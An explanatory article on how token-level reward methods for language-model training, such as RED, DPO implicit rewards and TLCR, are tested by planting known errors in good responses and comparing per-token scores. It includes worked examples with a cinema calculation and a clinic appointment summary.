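# Testing token-level rewards with planted errors and minimal edits

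## Rewards for whole responses and scores for single tokens

Planted-error testing checks token-level rewards, the scores that some methods for training language models give to each token in a response. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, a number or a punctuation mark. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on everything before it, but training usually grades the finished response as a whole. Several methods split that grade into one score per token, aiming to assign the blame for a bad response to the tokens that made it bad. To test whether they do, researchers insert a known mistake into a good response and compare the scores before and after.

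### Where the single number comes from

For open-ended tasks such as summarising a post or answering a question, the grade usually comes from a reward model. This is a second language model with an added output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. It learns from people's choices: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the standard formula for those choices:

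P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, R is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 0.8 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

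Developers then use the reward model in place of the annotators. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The usual set-up assigns the entire score to the last token, which marks the end of the response. Every other token gets zero, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The model answers "Yes" and repeats the claim as a full sentence, and the reward model gives the response 0.8. The end marker gets all of the 0.8, even though the word "Yes" settles whether the answer is right.

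Mathematics and programming tasks often need no reward model, because a program can check the final answer, but the difficulty is much the same. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO, a common algorithm for such tasks, compares several responses to one question and gives each response a single value based on how it did against the others. Every token in the response receives that value, whether it belongs to the decisive step or is a filler word such as "so".

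If a forty-word summary contains one wrong figure and gets a low reward, training makes all forty words less likely, although the other thirty-nine were fine. The single reward is still useful because those thirty-nine words also appear in summaries that score well. Over enough samples, the undeserved penalties cancel out while the penalties for wrong figures add up. But this takes many samples, and longer responses have more correct tokens for each wrong one.

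A token score is the number a method assigns to one token as its share of the reward or blame for the response. Reward redistribution means splitting a response's reward into token scores.

### Three ways to get a token score

The cheapest method reuses the reward model as it is. A reward model reads from left to right and has an internal state at every token, but RLHF normally takes a reading only at the end. Li and colleagues apply the same output layer at every position, which gives a running score for each prefix, that is, for the response up to that point. A token's score is the amount by which the running score changes when that token arrives:

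s(t) = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. In the Disney example, with invented numbers for the intermediate readings, the prompt alone might get 0.1 and the prompt followed by "Yes" might get 0.6. "Yes" then has a token score of 0.5. The later tokens move the running score about until it reaches 0.8, and between them they share the remaining 0.2.

When these differences are added up, the intermediate readings cancel, leaving the score of the whole response minus the score of the bare prompt, here 0.7. The language model has no control over the prompt, so the subtraction does not change which response is best. Li and colleagues can therefore replace the end-of-response reward in ordinary RLHF with the token scores without retraining the reward model, and they also allow a weighted mixture of the two. The intermediate readings are a weak point because the preference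 data cover only finished responses, so training does not ensure that the reward model gives a sensible number halfway through a sentence.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the preference pairs directly, and a reward function comes out of the mathematics. The starting point is the same goal as in RLHF: high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training. The ideal model for that goal gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Solving for the reward gives

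R(x, y) = β (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

and the last term drops out whenever one compares two responses to the same prompt. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the reward falls apart into one piece per token:

s(t) = β (log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

A token's score is positive if preference training made the token more likely than under the reference model, and negative if training made it less likely. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001, the trained model gives it 0.0001 and β is 0.1, the token scores about −0.23. A token scores zero if both models give it the same low probability.

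*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that each token's term in the DPO reward sum is meaningful on its own. The original derivation of DPO treated a whole response as one decision. *From r to Q* instead treats each token as a decision, and shows that for the ideal model a token's term equals its own reward plus the change it makes to the expected future reward. On this reading, a wrong figure lowers the score at the point where the model writes it, even if the annotator judges only the finished response. However, other sets of token rewards would fit the same preferences equally well. *ARCA* (2026) describes a later method, Reinforced Token Optimization, that uses DPO log ratios as per-token rewards in a further round of reinforcement learning.

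One can also train a model to judge tokens outright. For this the developers need examples of good and bad tokens, and preference data contain none. *TLCR* (2024) gets them from GPT-4. The researchers showed GPT-4 a prompt with its preferred and its rejected response, and asked it to improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced became negative examples, tokens that it put in became positive ones, and everything it left alone counted as neutral. A classifier D then learned to estimate the probability that a token is positive, given the prompt and the text before it. The token score stretches that probability over the range from −1 to 1:

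s(t) = 2 · D(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − 1

A token scores −1 if the classifier gives it a probability of 1 of being bad, and 0 if good and bad are equally likely. On edits held back from training, the classifier matched the labels 81.4% of the time. Those labels also came from GPT-4, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4's editing and gives little direct evidence of agreement with human judgement. In one printed example, a response to a question about who runs Mars Inc. names Elon Musk, and the classifier marks his name as negative. In another, it marks "samoosa" as negative in an otherwise decent description of a samosa, which the researchers attribute to the spelling.

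Researchers have continued to add methods. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) scores a token by its marginal effect on the reward, compared with an empty padding token. It estimates this effect from the reward model's gradients, without further training. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) first divides the reward among sentences, in shares that add up to the original reward, and then weights the tokens within each sentence. Zhao and colleagues compare a model's internal features at each token with those in correct and incorrect responses to the same question, and give higher scores to tokens whose features are more like those in the correct responses.

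### A salary of 250k

All these methods score every token, but it is hard to tell whether the scores are any good. They can't easily be checked against people's judgments of which tokens are to blame. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single token often has no clear meaning by itself and that even human annotators find tokens very hard to label. (It scores sentences instead, with the same subtraction of successive readings that RED applies to tokens.) So there is no answer key for a whole response, but one can make an answer key for one spot in it by putting a mistake there.

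The simplest form of this test goes back to a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained the language model Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone who told an interviewer they expected $38,000 to $45,000 has been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job and wonders whether to negotiate. A correct summary gives the offer as "38k" and calls the job a great entry level position. The researchers made a copy that changes the offer to "250k" and the job to a management position, and left the other words alone. Then they computed the DPO score of every token in both versions and printed the two texts side by side, with each token shaded by its score.

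In this example, "250k" is a planted error, a known mistake that someone deliberately wrote into an otherwise good response. The post shows that the figure is wrong, so calling it a mistake is not a matter of taste. The correct summary and the altered copy form an edited pair. Strictly, the members of an edited pair differ by one small edit, but Rafailov and colleagues made two in the same copy, so their example is better treated as two pairs combined. The edit site is the set of tokens that differ. Here, the original has "38" where the copy has "250", and later "entry level" where the copy has "management".

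The site drop is the fall in token score at the edit site from the original to the copy with the error. Since "entry level" is two words and "management" is one, the two sides of a site need not have the same number of tokens, and an average takes care of that:

site drop = mean score of the original tokens at the site − mean score of the tokens that replaced them

Hypothetical scores of 0.1 for "38" and −0.4 for "250" would give a site drop of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues use the same difference with the opposite sign and divide it by the spread of scores across the original response to make drops from different responses comparable.

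A change in token scores anywhere else is an off-site change. With any of the three formulas above, a token's score depends only on the token and what comes before it. The tokens before "250k" therefore have the same scores in both versions, however good or bad the method is. Off-site changes can appear only after "250k", where the words are the same in both versions but follow a false statement in one of them.

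Rafailov and colleagues reported that the model "successfully identifies the tokens corresponding to the erroneous statements" and gives the remaining tokens comparable values in both versions. They took this as a sign that DPO can do credit assignment, even though the preference data compared only whole summaries. In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which of many actions earned a reward or a penalty. The second error still stood out in the scores, even though the 250k salary was already in the model's context when it reached "management position" and a high salary fits a management job. The scores also stayed reasonable on the words between the two errors. The researchers took this to suggest that the model could combine what it had learned from separate examples, an ability they connect with "stitching" in the reinforcement learning literature.

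An appendix adds two more altered summaries. One mentions a "busted knee" when the original post is by a runner with shin splints, and the other mentions an "iPhone" when the post is about cameras for shooting music videos. The researchers report that the scores single out the erroneous tokens in both, and that DPO ranks the correct summary above the altered one in all three examples.

The evidence is thin, consisting of three posts, one model and shaded pictures with no scores printed. A reader can see that some tokens are darker than others but cannot calculate a site drop. There is also no altered summary that remains correct, which would show how much the shading changes when a word is merely swapped. Rafailov and colleagues described their evidence as qualitative, called the results encouraging, and asked for "further large-scale study". Later experiments were quantitative. Zhao and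 colleagues scored 304 planted errors and 120 edits that repaired a mistake.

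## What a sound token score should do at an error

How a token score should change at a planted error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Although a drop is the obvious prediction, a good scorer can leave the score almost unchanged there, and a large drop can come from a bad scorer.

### Correctness, prospects and the reward model's verdict

Suppose a cinema sells 12 tickets at £15 each and pays £40 to hire the film. A language model is asked how much the cinema keeps, and it starts its solution with "12 × 15 = 170", although the product is 180.

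One possible target is local correctness, which means whether a token or step is right given the question and the text before it. By this standard 170 is wrong, whatever the model writes next. The next line, "170 − 40 = 130", is harder to label because it subtracts correctly from a wrong number. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a convention that marks every step after the first error as incorrect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, instead delete the later steps from their training data, reasoning that the validity of those steps no longer matters.

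A token score could also measure how much a token changes the expected final reward. Let V be the average reward that a particular model would earn if it continued many times from a given prefix. When the only reward comes at the end, the change that a token makes to V is its advantage:

A(t) = V(x, y₁…yₜ) − V(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage of "170" is −0.7 if the model gets the cinema problem right 90% of the time before writing it and 20% of the time afterwards. A model that habitually rechecks its multiplication might still succeed 85% of the time afterwards, which makes the advantage only −0.05, although the arithmetic is just as wrong. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between process reward models, which score whether the current step is correct, and value models, which predict whether the solution will reach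 a correct answer.

The last target is the reward model's score for the whole response. Methods such as RED divide this score among the tokens but can't correct it. If the reward model doesn't detect the wrong product and gives both solutions 0.8, there is no overall drop to divide. The missing drop at the error is then a fault in the reward model, and the method of dividing the score may still be sound.

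A planted error by itself can only test whether a score tracks local correctness. To test the score as an advantage, researchers first have to check that the edit changed the expected reward, and to test it as a share of the verdict, they first have to check that the edit changed the verdict.

### Where the lost reward goes

RED's token scores add up to the response's reward minus the prompt's. Write y for the original and y′ for the copy with the error. Both have the same prompt, so its reward cancels when one total is subtracted from the other:

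R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = sum of token scores in y − sum of token scores in y′

The unchanged scores before the edit cancel too. All of the lost reward must therefore show up from the edit site onwards:

fall in total reward = summed fall at the edit site + summed falls after it

This equation uses sums, whereas the site drop is a difference of averages. The two are equal when the site is a single token in each version. DPO scores satisfy the same equation if R is DPO's implicit reward. TLCR's classifier scores do not, because they are not constrained to sum to a reward.

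The two versions have equal running scores just before the edit, so the summed fall at the site is the gap between their running scores just after it. That gap depends only on the scores of two unfinished responses, and scoring unfinished responses is RED's weak point.

In an invented example, a clinic writes to tell a patient that their appointment has moved from Tuesday to Thursday at 9 and will include a blood test. A correct summary reads "Your appointment is now on Thursday at 9. Skip breakfast, because Thursday's visit includes a blood test." The copy with the planted error changes the first "Thursday" to "Tuesday" and keeps every other word.

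| Text | Scores in the original | Scores in the copy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your appointment is now on" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Thursday" or "Tuesday" | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| "at 9. Skip breakfast, because" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Thursday's" | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| "visit includes a blood test." | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Whole response | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 |

The total falls by 2.0, but the edit site accounts for only 0.5 of that. More than half of the fall occurs at "Thursday's", which is correct and appears in both versions.

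This is a poor result for a measure of local correctness. The clinic's message establishes the correct day, so the score should assign all the blame to "Tuesday" and none to "Thursday's".

A site drop of 0.5 is exactly right as a measure of advantage if summaries that continue from "now on Tuesday" earn 0.5 less on average than summaries that continue from "now on Thursday". This could happen if the reward model penalises a wrong weekday lightly and a self-contradiction heavily, because few continuations would go on to contradict themselves. If the average difference is 1.9, the scorer registers most of the damage too late.

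If a token score is meant to be a word's share of the overall score, the right value depends on how the score is divided. If each word gets the change in score when it arrives, "Tuesday" gets −0.5. If each word is scored by replacing it, "Tuesday" gets −2.0, because putting "Thursday" back restores all 2.0 points. The reward model is mainly penalising a clash between two words, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide that penalty between them.

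### Moving the drop without changing the goal

There is also a mathematical reason why a valid reward need not drop at the error. Take any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every possible text so far. Then add the change in Φ to each token's score:

new s(t) = s(t) + Φ(x, y₁…yₜ) − Φ(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

This is potential-based shaping. When we add up the new scores, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving only its value at the end minus its value at the prompt. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the total changes by the same amount for all responses to a prompt, so the best response and the optimal policy stay the same.

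Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such a change leaves the optimal policy the same. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in this case the language model's probabilities for the next token. Their general formula multiplies the new value of Φ by a discount factor, which is normally 1 in language-model training. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of change except rescaling the reward can make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result to describe all changes that preserve optimal policies.

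In the clinic example, let Φ be −1.5 for the unfinished copy from "Tuesday" onwards, and zero everywhere else. The score of "Tuesday" falls from −0.3 to −1.8, so the site drop grows to 2.0. The last token's score rises by 1.5, so the total is still −0.6. Now let Φ be +0.5 over the same stretch. "Tuesday" scores 0.2, the same as "Thursday" in the original, so the site drop is zero. Each summary gets the same total from the original scorer as from these two, and all three have the same optimal policy, but their site drops are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.

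The condition at the end of the response is essential. If Φ were still −1.5 for the finished copy, its total would be −2.1, and the scorer would have changed the verdict as well as the timing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential in finite-length tasks. The potential does not have to be accurate, so the guarantee also covers absurd ways of assigning blame. The same paper cites a result that the guarantee holds even if Φ changes during training, but *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee does not directly apply when Φ and the policy change together. This disagreement matters only for training, since the scorer stays fixed in a test on edited pairs.

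RED is a case of reward shaping. If the whole reward starts on the last token, and the potential Φ is the running score for unfinished responses and zero at the end, the shaped token scores are exactly the prefix differences. Li and colleagues use this to argue that RED leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The same argument would hold for a running score that changes at the wrong tokens. The potential can still affect how fast a model learns, and Ng and colleagues found that well-chosen potentials substantially reduced learning time.

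Shaping changes token rewards but not the advantage. It lowers V at each prefix by Φ at that prefix, which exactly offsets what it adds to the token's reward. Li and colleagues write out the proof and point out that policy-gradient methods, the family of training algorithms they use, update the model only through the advantage. Once researchers have fixed the final reward and the model that continues the text, each token has one true advantage, and they can compare a site drop with it.

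DPO's formula singles out this version of the reward. In symbols, the result that Rafailov and colleagues proved for the ideal model is

β log(π*(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)) = r(t) + V*(after yₜ) − V*(before yₜ)

where π* is the ideal model, r is the token's own reward, and V* is the expected future reward if the ideal model continues. The right-hand side is a shaped reward with V* as its potential, and it is also the ideal model's advantage. A site drop in DPO scores is therefore an estimate of a drop in advantage, as far as the trained model comes close to the ideal one.

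### Estimating the change by sampling

V must be estimated because the text doesn't show it directly. For problems with checkable answers, one can cut the response at some point and have a model complete it N times. If M completions reach the correct answer, the continuation success at that point is M/N. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) notes that this kind of sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the value under the sampling policy.

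An edited pair can be tested by cutting both versions immediately after the edit and sampling continuations from each. Zhao and colleagues sampled 32 per version. The two versions had the same value before the edit, so the difference in continuation success estimates the difference in advantage at the edit. Checking the final answers of the uncut versions would not work. The edited cinema solution contains "12 × 15 = 170" but continues with the original "180 − 40 = 140", so it still ends with the right answer.

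The estimates are noisy. With a true success rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.18 for 8 completions and 0.09 for 32. Comparing two versions with 32 completions each gives a standard error of about 0.125 for the difference. This takes 64 completions per pair, which is feasible for a few hundred pairs. Estimating V after every token of a 400-token solution at the same precision would take 12,800 completions. Zhang and colleagues used 8 completions per step to label training data. They called the estimates crude and high in variance, but thought the extra computation needed for more completions might outweigh the benefit.

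The result also depends on which model writes the continuations, and a larger sample does not remove that dependence. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared labels from seven Qwen models with human labels of individual solution steps. They counted a step as correct if at least one of the model's continuations reached the right answer. The labels matched the human ones for 61% to 67% of steps, and a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% after another language model screened out continuations that had succeeded by explicitly correcting the step being labelled.

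Part of the mismatch comes from the counting rule, which labels a step correct if at least one of 8 continuations succeeds. If a wrong step still leaves a 20% chance of success, the rule will label it correct 83% of the time. A better rule would not remove the mismatch altogether. *SCAN* (2025) notes that labels of this kind measure the completing model's potential to reach the answer, which differs from the correctness of the step. Xie and colleagues treat this difference as label noise because they want to know whether the step is correct, but for someone who wants the advantage, it is part of what the labels should measure.

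Researchers have to choose the continuing model deliberately. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) studies this choice for training, where the "prover" is the model whose chance of success defines progress. A very weak prover fails almost everywhere, so even a serious error barely changes its success rate. A very capable one may not help either, because it may solve the problem from almost any starting point. For testing a token score that will be used in training, the natural choice is the model under training, since the algorithm is trying to estimate that model's own advantage.

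A summary or a piece of advice has no final answer to check. One can instead average the reward model's scores over the completions, but then the estimate won't reflect any error that the reward model fails to detect.

### Errors that call for a different pattern

An error is recoverable if the model would probably notice and repair it. At such an error, a score for local correctness should drop fully, while a score for advantage should drop only slightly. Zhang and colleagues trained two process reward models from the same base model, one on human labels and the other on Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose labels are based on continuation success. They tested both on 521 solutions that contained a wrong step but still reached the correct answer. Averaged over four problem sets, the model trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of these solutions, and the model trained on continuation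 labels in 3.8%. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the problems they draw on, but one would expect a gap in this direction if continuation labels do not penalize recoverable errors.

An edited copy never contains a correction of the error, because its later words are fixed in advance. The value may therefore stay high at the error and fall later, once a correction has become unlikely. This later fall is an off-site change, but it is correct behavior for an advantage score.

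Other errors can't be detected until later in the text. Suppose a story introduces Marta as "the youngest child", and two paragraphs later her brother drives her to the station. The edited copy introduces her as "an only child". Nothing is wrong at that point, and a model continuing from there would usually write a story without a brother. The advantage at the edit site is therefore close to zero, and the drop should come at "brother", a word that is the same in both versions. A researcher who checked only the edit site would wrongly record a failure by the scorer. Researchers can screen out such cases by showing someone the prompt and the text up to the end of the edit, and asking whether anything is wrong yet.

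Some errors are harmless even if they are never corrected, such as a misspelling in a mathematical solution or a miscalculated number that the solution never uses. A score for local correctness should still drop at such an error, but a score for continuation success should hardly change. A reward model's score may or may not drop, since annotators who chose between whole responses may have cared about spelling. TLCR's low score for "samoosa" is reasonable if the score is meant to flag what an editor would fix, but wrong if it is meant to track whether a reader gets the right information.

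This assumes that the scorer reads from left to right. A scorer that reads the whole response first can also change the scores of tokens before the error. ABC, a method that Li and colleagues compare with RED, distributes the final reward according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each token. If the opening word has a weight of 0.1 and the planted error lowers the reward from 1.0 to −1.0, that word's score falls from 0.1 to −0.1, although the word is unchanged and comes before the error. For such a scorer, the sum of changes has to include the tokens before the edit. If the original text contains "only child" and the planted error is a mention of a brother, the scorer may even assign most of the penalty to "only child". This is a defensible way to divide the final reward, because removing either phrase removes the contradiction, but it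 is wrong as an advantage, because the story had no contradiction until the brother appeared.

Training can also shift blame for an error onto earlier steps. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that reward models trained on final outcomes tend to score intermediate steps too low, because a later mistake can hide the fact that earlier steps were correct. A model with this fault may undervalue sound opening steps even though it reads strictly from left to right. Comparing an edited pair cannot reveal the fault in the steps before the edit, because their scores are too low by the same amount in both versions.

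## How an edited pair is made

Take again the cinema that sells 12 tickets at £15 each and pays £40 to hire the film. Suppose a language model has solved the problem correctly:

"12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 40 = 140. The cinema keeps £140."

To make an edited pair, a researcher checks that the original solution is correct, picks a site, writes an error there and makes sure that nothing else has changed. Someone then confirms that the edited copy contains exactly one error and discards doubtful pairs. Carelessness at any of these steps can make a scorer look better or worse than it is.

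### A good response and a place to spoil it

Every step of the original solution has to be right. If it already contains an error, the edited copy has two, and a scorer that has already marked the solution down may react less to the planted one. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that every step is right, since a solution can take a wrong step and still reach it. In the cinema solution, a calculator can check the arithmetic in both equations. A person or a second model still has to check that they are the right equations for the problem, because a wrong one such as 12 + 15 = 27 would also pass the calculator check.

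Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, trained a model to mark wrong tokens in image descriptions, using planted errors as training data. They labelled every token of the original captions as correct, on the grounds that people had written them. People did write the 14,639 captions from one of the two sources. The other 94,684 were paragraphs that the language model Llama-3.1-70B had composed from people's short answers to questions about an image, so any detail that Llama got wrong was labelled correct.

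The next step is to choose where to make the edit. The first "180" is a good choice because the text before it determines what the number should be and the rest of the solution depends on it. The last "140" is a poor choice for studying an error's consequences because nothing comes after it. Changing the price from 15 to 16 is worse still. The line would then read "12 × 16 = 180", which contradicts the question and is also false as arithmetic, so a single edit would plant two errors.

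Zhao and colleagues let a language model, Qwen3-32B, choose the step to edit. This is convenient, but the model may keep choosing the most obvious number. Drawing at random from a list of suitable sites avoids that. *HSCR* (2025) describes a more targeted method for models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers compute the model's next-token scores with the full image and again with 70% of the image's tokens removed, then edit the tokens whose scores differ most. These tokens depend most on the image and are useful for training, but a site drop measured only on them would not show how a scorer treats other tokens.

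The scorer under test should not be used to choose which tokens to replace. If a researcher picks the tokens with the highest scores, almost any replacement will lower the score.

### People, rules and models as editors

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used edits made by people. They had trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. To find out what the models had learned, they asked annotators to improve existing summaries with minimal edits. A different annotator then chose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the edited version higher about 83% of the time, and people chose it about 85% of the time.

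Unlike a planted error, the edit here improves the text, so the unedited summary can serve as the copy with the error. This has the advantage that nobody put the error there on purpose.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared summaries with versions that reversed the roles of the people involved. In a made-up example, "my sister owes me money" would become "I owe my sister money". The larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time, and a smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, about 93%. Both versions use nearly the same words, so a reward model can't distinguish them by vocabulary alone. These tests are forerunners of the token-level ones, but the reward models gave only one score per summary, so the results show how often the edit lowered the score, not which words lowered it.

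They found that people rejected roughly one in seven of the edits that another person had meant as an improvement. Some of this is disagreement about taste, which is a reason to plant errors of fact, but it also means that an editor's intention isn't enough to establish which version is better. When an edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% to 66% of the time, depending on whether one uses the figure in the main text or the appendix. If a planted error adds words, the extra length may offset some of the reward lost to the error, so the two versions should be about equally long.

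Editing by hand is also slow. Fu and colleagues timed three annotators correcting captions when their only guidance was a good-or-bad verdict on the whole caption. The annotators averaged 111 seconds per caption, and at that rate 1,000 edits take about 31 hours.

A fixed rule does the same job almost instantly. For the cinema solution, the rule "subtract 10 from the result of a multiplication" turns 180 into 170. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used rules to plant bugs in 400 correct Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks that come with tests. The rules make small changes, such as altering a comparison or reversing a sort order. Half of the resulting bugs can be undone by editing one token, and 92% by editing at most two. They chose rules over a language model because rules give finer control over each bug's location and type, and because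 the smallest correct repair is then known exactly.

But a rule edits text without regard to its meaning. It may change "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a program where the two values are never equal, which leaves the program correct. Rules also produce the same few errors repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to repair rule-made bugs, and it fixed 93% of new bugs made by the same rules but only 46% of those made by other rules. If a scorer has trained on planted errors, a test should therefore use different rules from those that made the training errors.

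Language models can also edit ordinary prose, which has few words that a fixed rule can swap. Fu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a caption and asked for a new one that was "nearly identical" apart from one or two very small changes. The new caption had to be realistic, and the change had to be visible in the picture. They did this separately for eight kinds of change, including colour, number, position and written text, with rules and examples for each. Llama received only the caption, not the image. *HSCR* takes replacements from the image model itself, choosing tokens that depend little on the picture and often match what the model would hallucinate.

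A clean pair should have only one change, but the prompts ask for "1 or 2", and some of their examples go further. In one, a corgi on a chair becomes a dachshund on a couch. In another, a white board turns black, and a tiny crystal Superman standing on a stack of books becomes a plastic Batman in front of it. Extra changes do little harm in training data, where each changed word can be a correct example of a false word, but they are a nuisance in a test of token scores, because the scorer has already seen the first change when it scores the second.

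### Keeping the edit small

A language model asked to change one quality of a response may change others too. For instance, a rewrite meant to make an answer less clear may also make it longer. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to make responses worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, while changing as little else as possible, and used the results to train reward models. They describe the ideal edit, in which only the chosen quality changes, as intractable for text, and accept that other qualities may change too.

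Zhu and colleagues measured how far models overshoot when they repair code. They had planted the bugs themselves, so they knew the smallest repair and could compare a model's repair with it. Their measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, here counted in tokens and divided by the length of the longer text:

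excess = d(model's repair, damaged code) − d(smallest repair, damaged code)

An excess of zero means the model changed only as much as it had to. The excess averaged 0.195 over 50 combinations of model and settings, so in a function of 100 tokens a model changed roughly 20 more than necessary. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 when changing a single line would have been enough. These figures cover only repairs that passed all the tests.

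Some large repairs could be different but reasonable solutions. Zhu and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand without knowing which model had written them. Of those they could classify, 82% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternatives.

Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 combinations. Larger models did not reliably reduce it, and in one family of coding models it rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Letting a model reason first helped some models but not others.

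These measurements are of bug repairs, and a model may make more or fewer unnecessary changes when planting an error. Unnecessary changes are still a plausible risk. A model asked for one wrong number might return "Ticket sales come to 12 × 15 = 170", adding a few words of explanation along with the error.

Those extra words can lower the score by themselves, so that a response to the wording is counted as detecting an error. They can also hide a real drop. If "170" scores 1.0 less than "180" and the rewrite also changes nine harmless words whose scores stay the same, the average drop over the ten changed words is only 0.1.

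The simplest protection is to ask the model for only the old words and their replacement, and have a program make the substitution. A program can also compare the finished texts and reject any copy that differs outside the chosen site. For edits that have to reword a whole sentence, a double-rewrite correction compares two rewritten texts, so that both have the side effects of rewriting.

### One error, confirmed

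A small edit may not introduce an error, so the next step is to have someone judge both versions without knowing which one was edited. A judge who expects a mistake is likely to find one. Zhao and colleagues used a second, blind pass of Qwen3-32B, the same model that had written the edits. This catches careless edits, but if the model has a fact wrong, it may repeat that mistake when it judges its own edit.

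An outside check is better where one exists. Zhu and colleagues ran every damaged program through the tests for its task and kept it only if it failed. A failed test proves that a program has at least one error but doesn't show how many. Of their 400 programs, 168 contained two planted changes, but the number planted in each program is known from the rules. Checking the cinema copy with a calculator shows that 12 × 15 = 170 is false and 180 − 40 = 140 is true.

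For captions, Fu and colleagues had a language model check that the copy was not a paraphrase of the original and that it differed in the requested way. This check removes copies that only replace "couch" with "sofa". It is less useful when the edit adds a claim. One of their examples turns "A soldier" into "A soldier has no sword in hand", which may well be true of the picture. Their check for short answers to questions tested truth more directly. A model judged the altered answer against a description of the scene, and they discarded the answers it accepted as valid.

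Without such a check, a perfect scorer looks imperfect. Suppose 15 of 100 planted errors are not really errors, and its score drops by 1.0 at each of the 85 real errors but does not change at the other 15. The average drop is 0.85, so the scorer seems to have missed 15 errors.

Researchers should remove doubtful pairs, but they must not use the scores under test to identify them. Srivastava and colleagues kept only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was unsure or wrong. That makes sense for training, since a reward model learns little from pairs it already gets right. In a test of that same reward model, it would guarantee a bad result, just as removing every pair without a site drop would guarantee a good one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, filtered pairs by their text instead. They rewrote rejected responses to add one superficial feature that a reward model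 seemed to favor, then checked that the feature was present and that the preferred response was still better.

Discarding pairs also narrows what the test covers. Fu and colleagues got a usable change of colour or another visual attribute for 91% of the captions that Llama had assembled, but a usable change of position for only 48%. Captions that mention no positions can't be edited this way. Zhao and colleagues likewise dropped steps that were hard to edit, so their results apply to steps where a small, clear error is possible. Researchers can help readers by reporting how many pairs they lost at each stage and why.

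### The rest of the solution

After the edit, the second equation in the cinema copy starts from a number that the first no longer produces. One can keep the text after the error, delete it, or have a model write a new ending.

| Treatment | After "12 × 15 = 170." | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | "180 − 40 = 140. The cinema keeps £140." | Whether the scorer blames "170" and spares the unchanged words after it |
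| Regenerate it | "170 − 40 = 130. The cinema keeps £130." or perhaps a correction | How later scores and the total reward change when the error takes its course |
| Cut it off | Nothing | How often a model can still reach the right answer |

A scorer that reads from left to right gives the same site drop in all three cases, because its score for "170" cannot depend on what follows. The choice does matter for off-site changes, the reward for the whole response, and any scorer that reads to the end before it scores any token.

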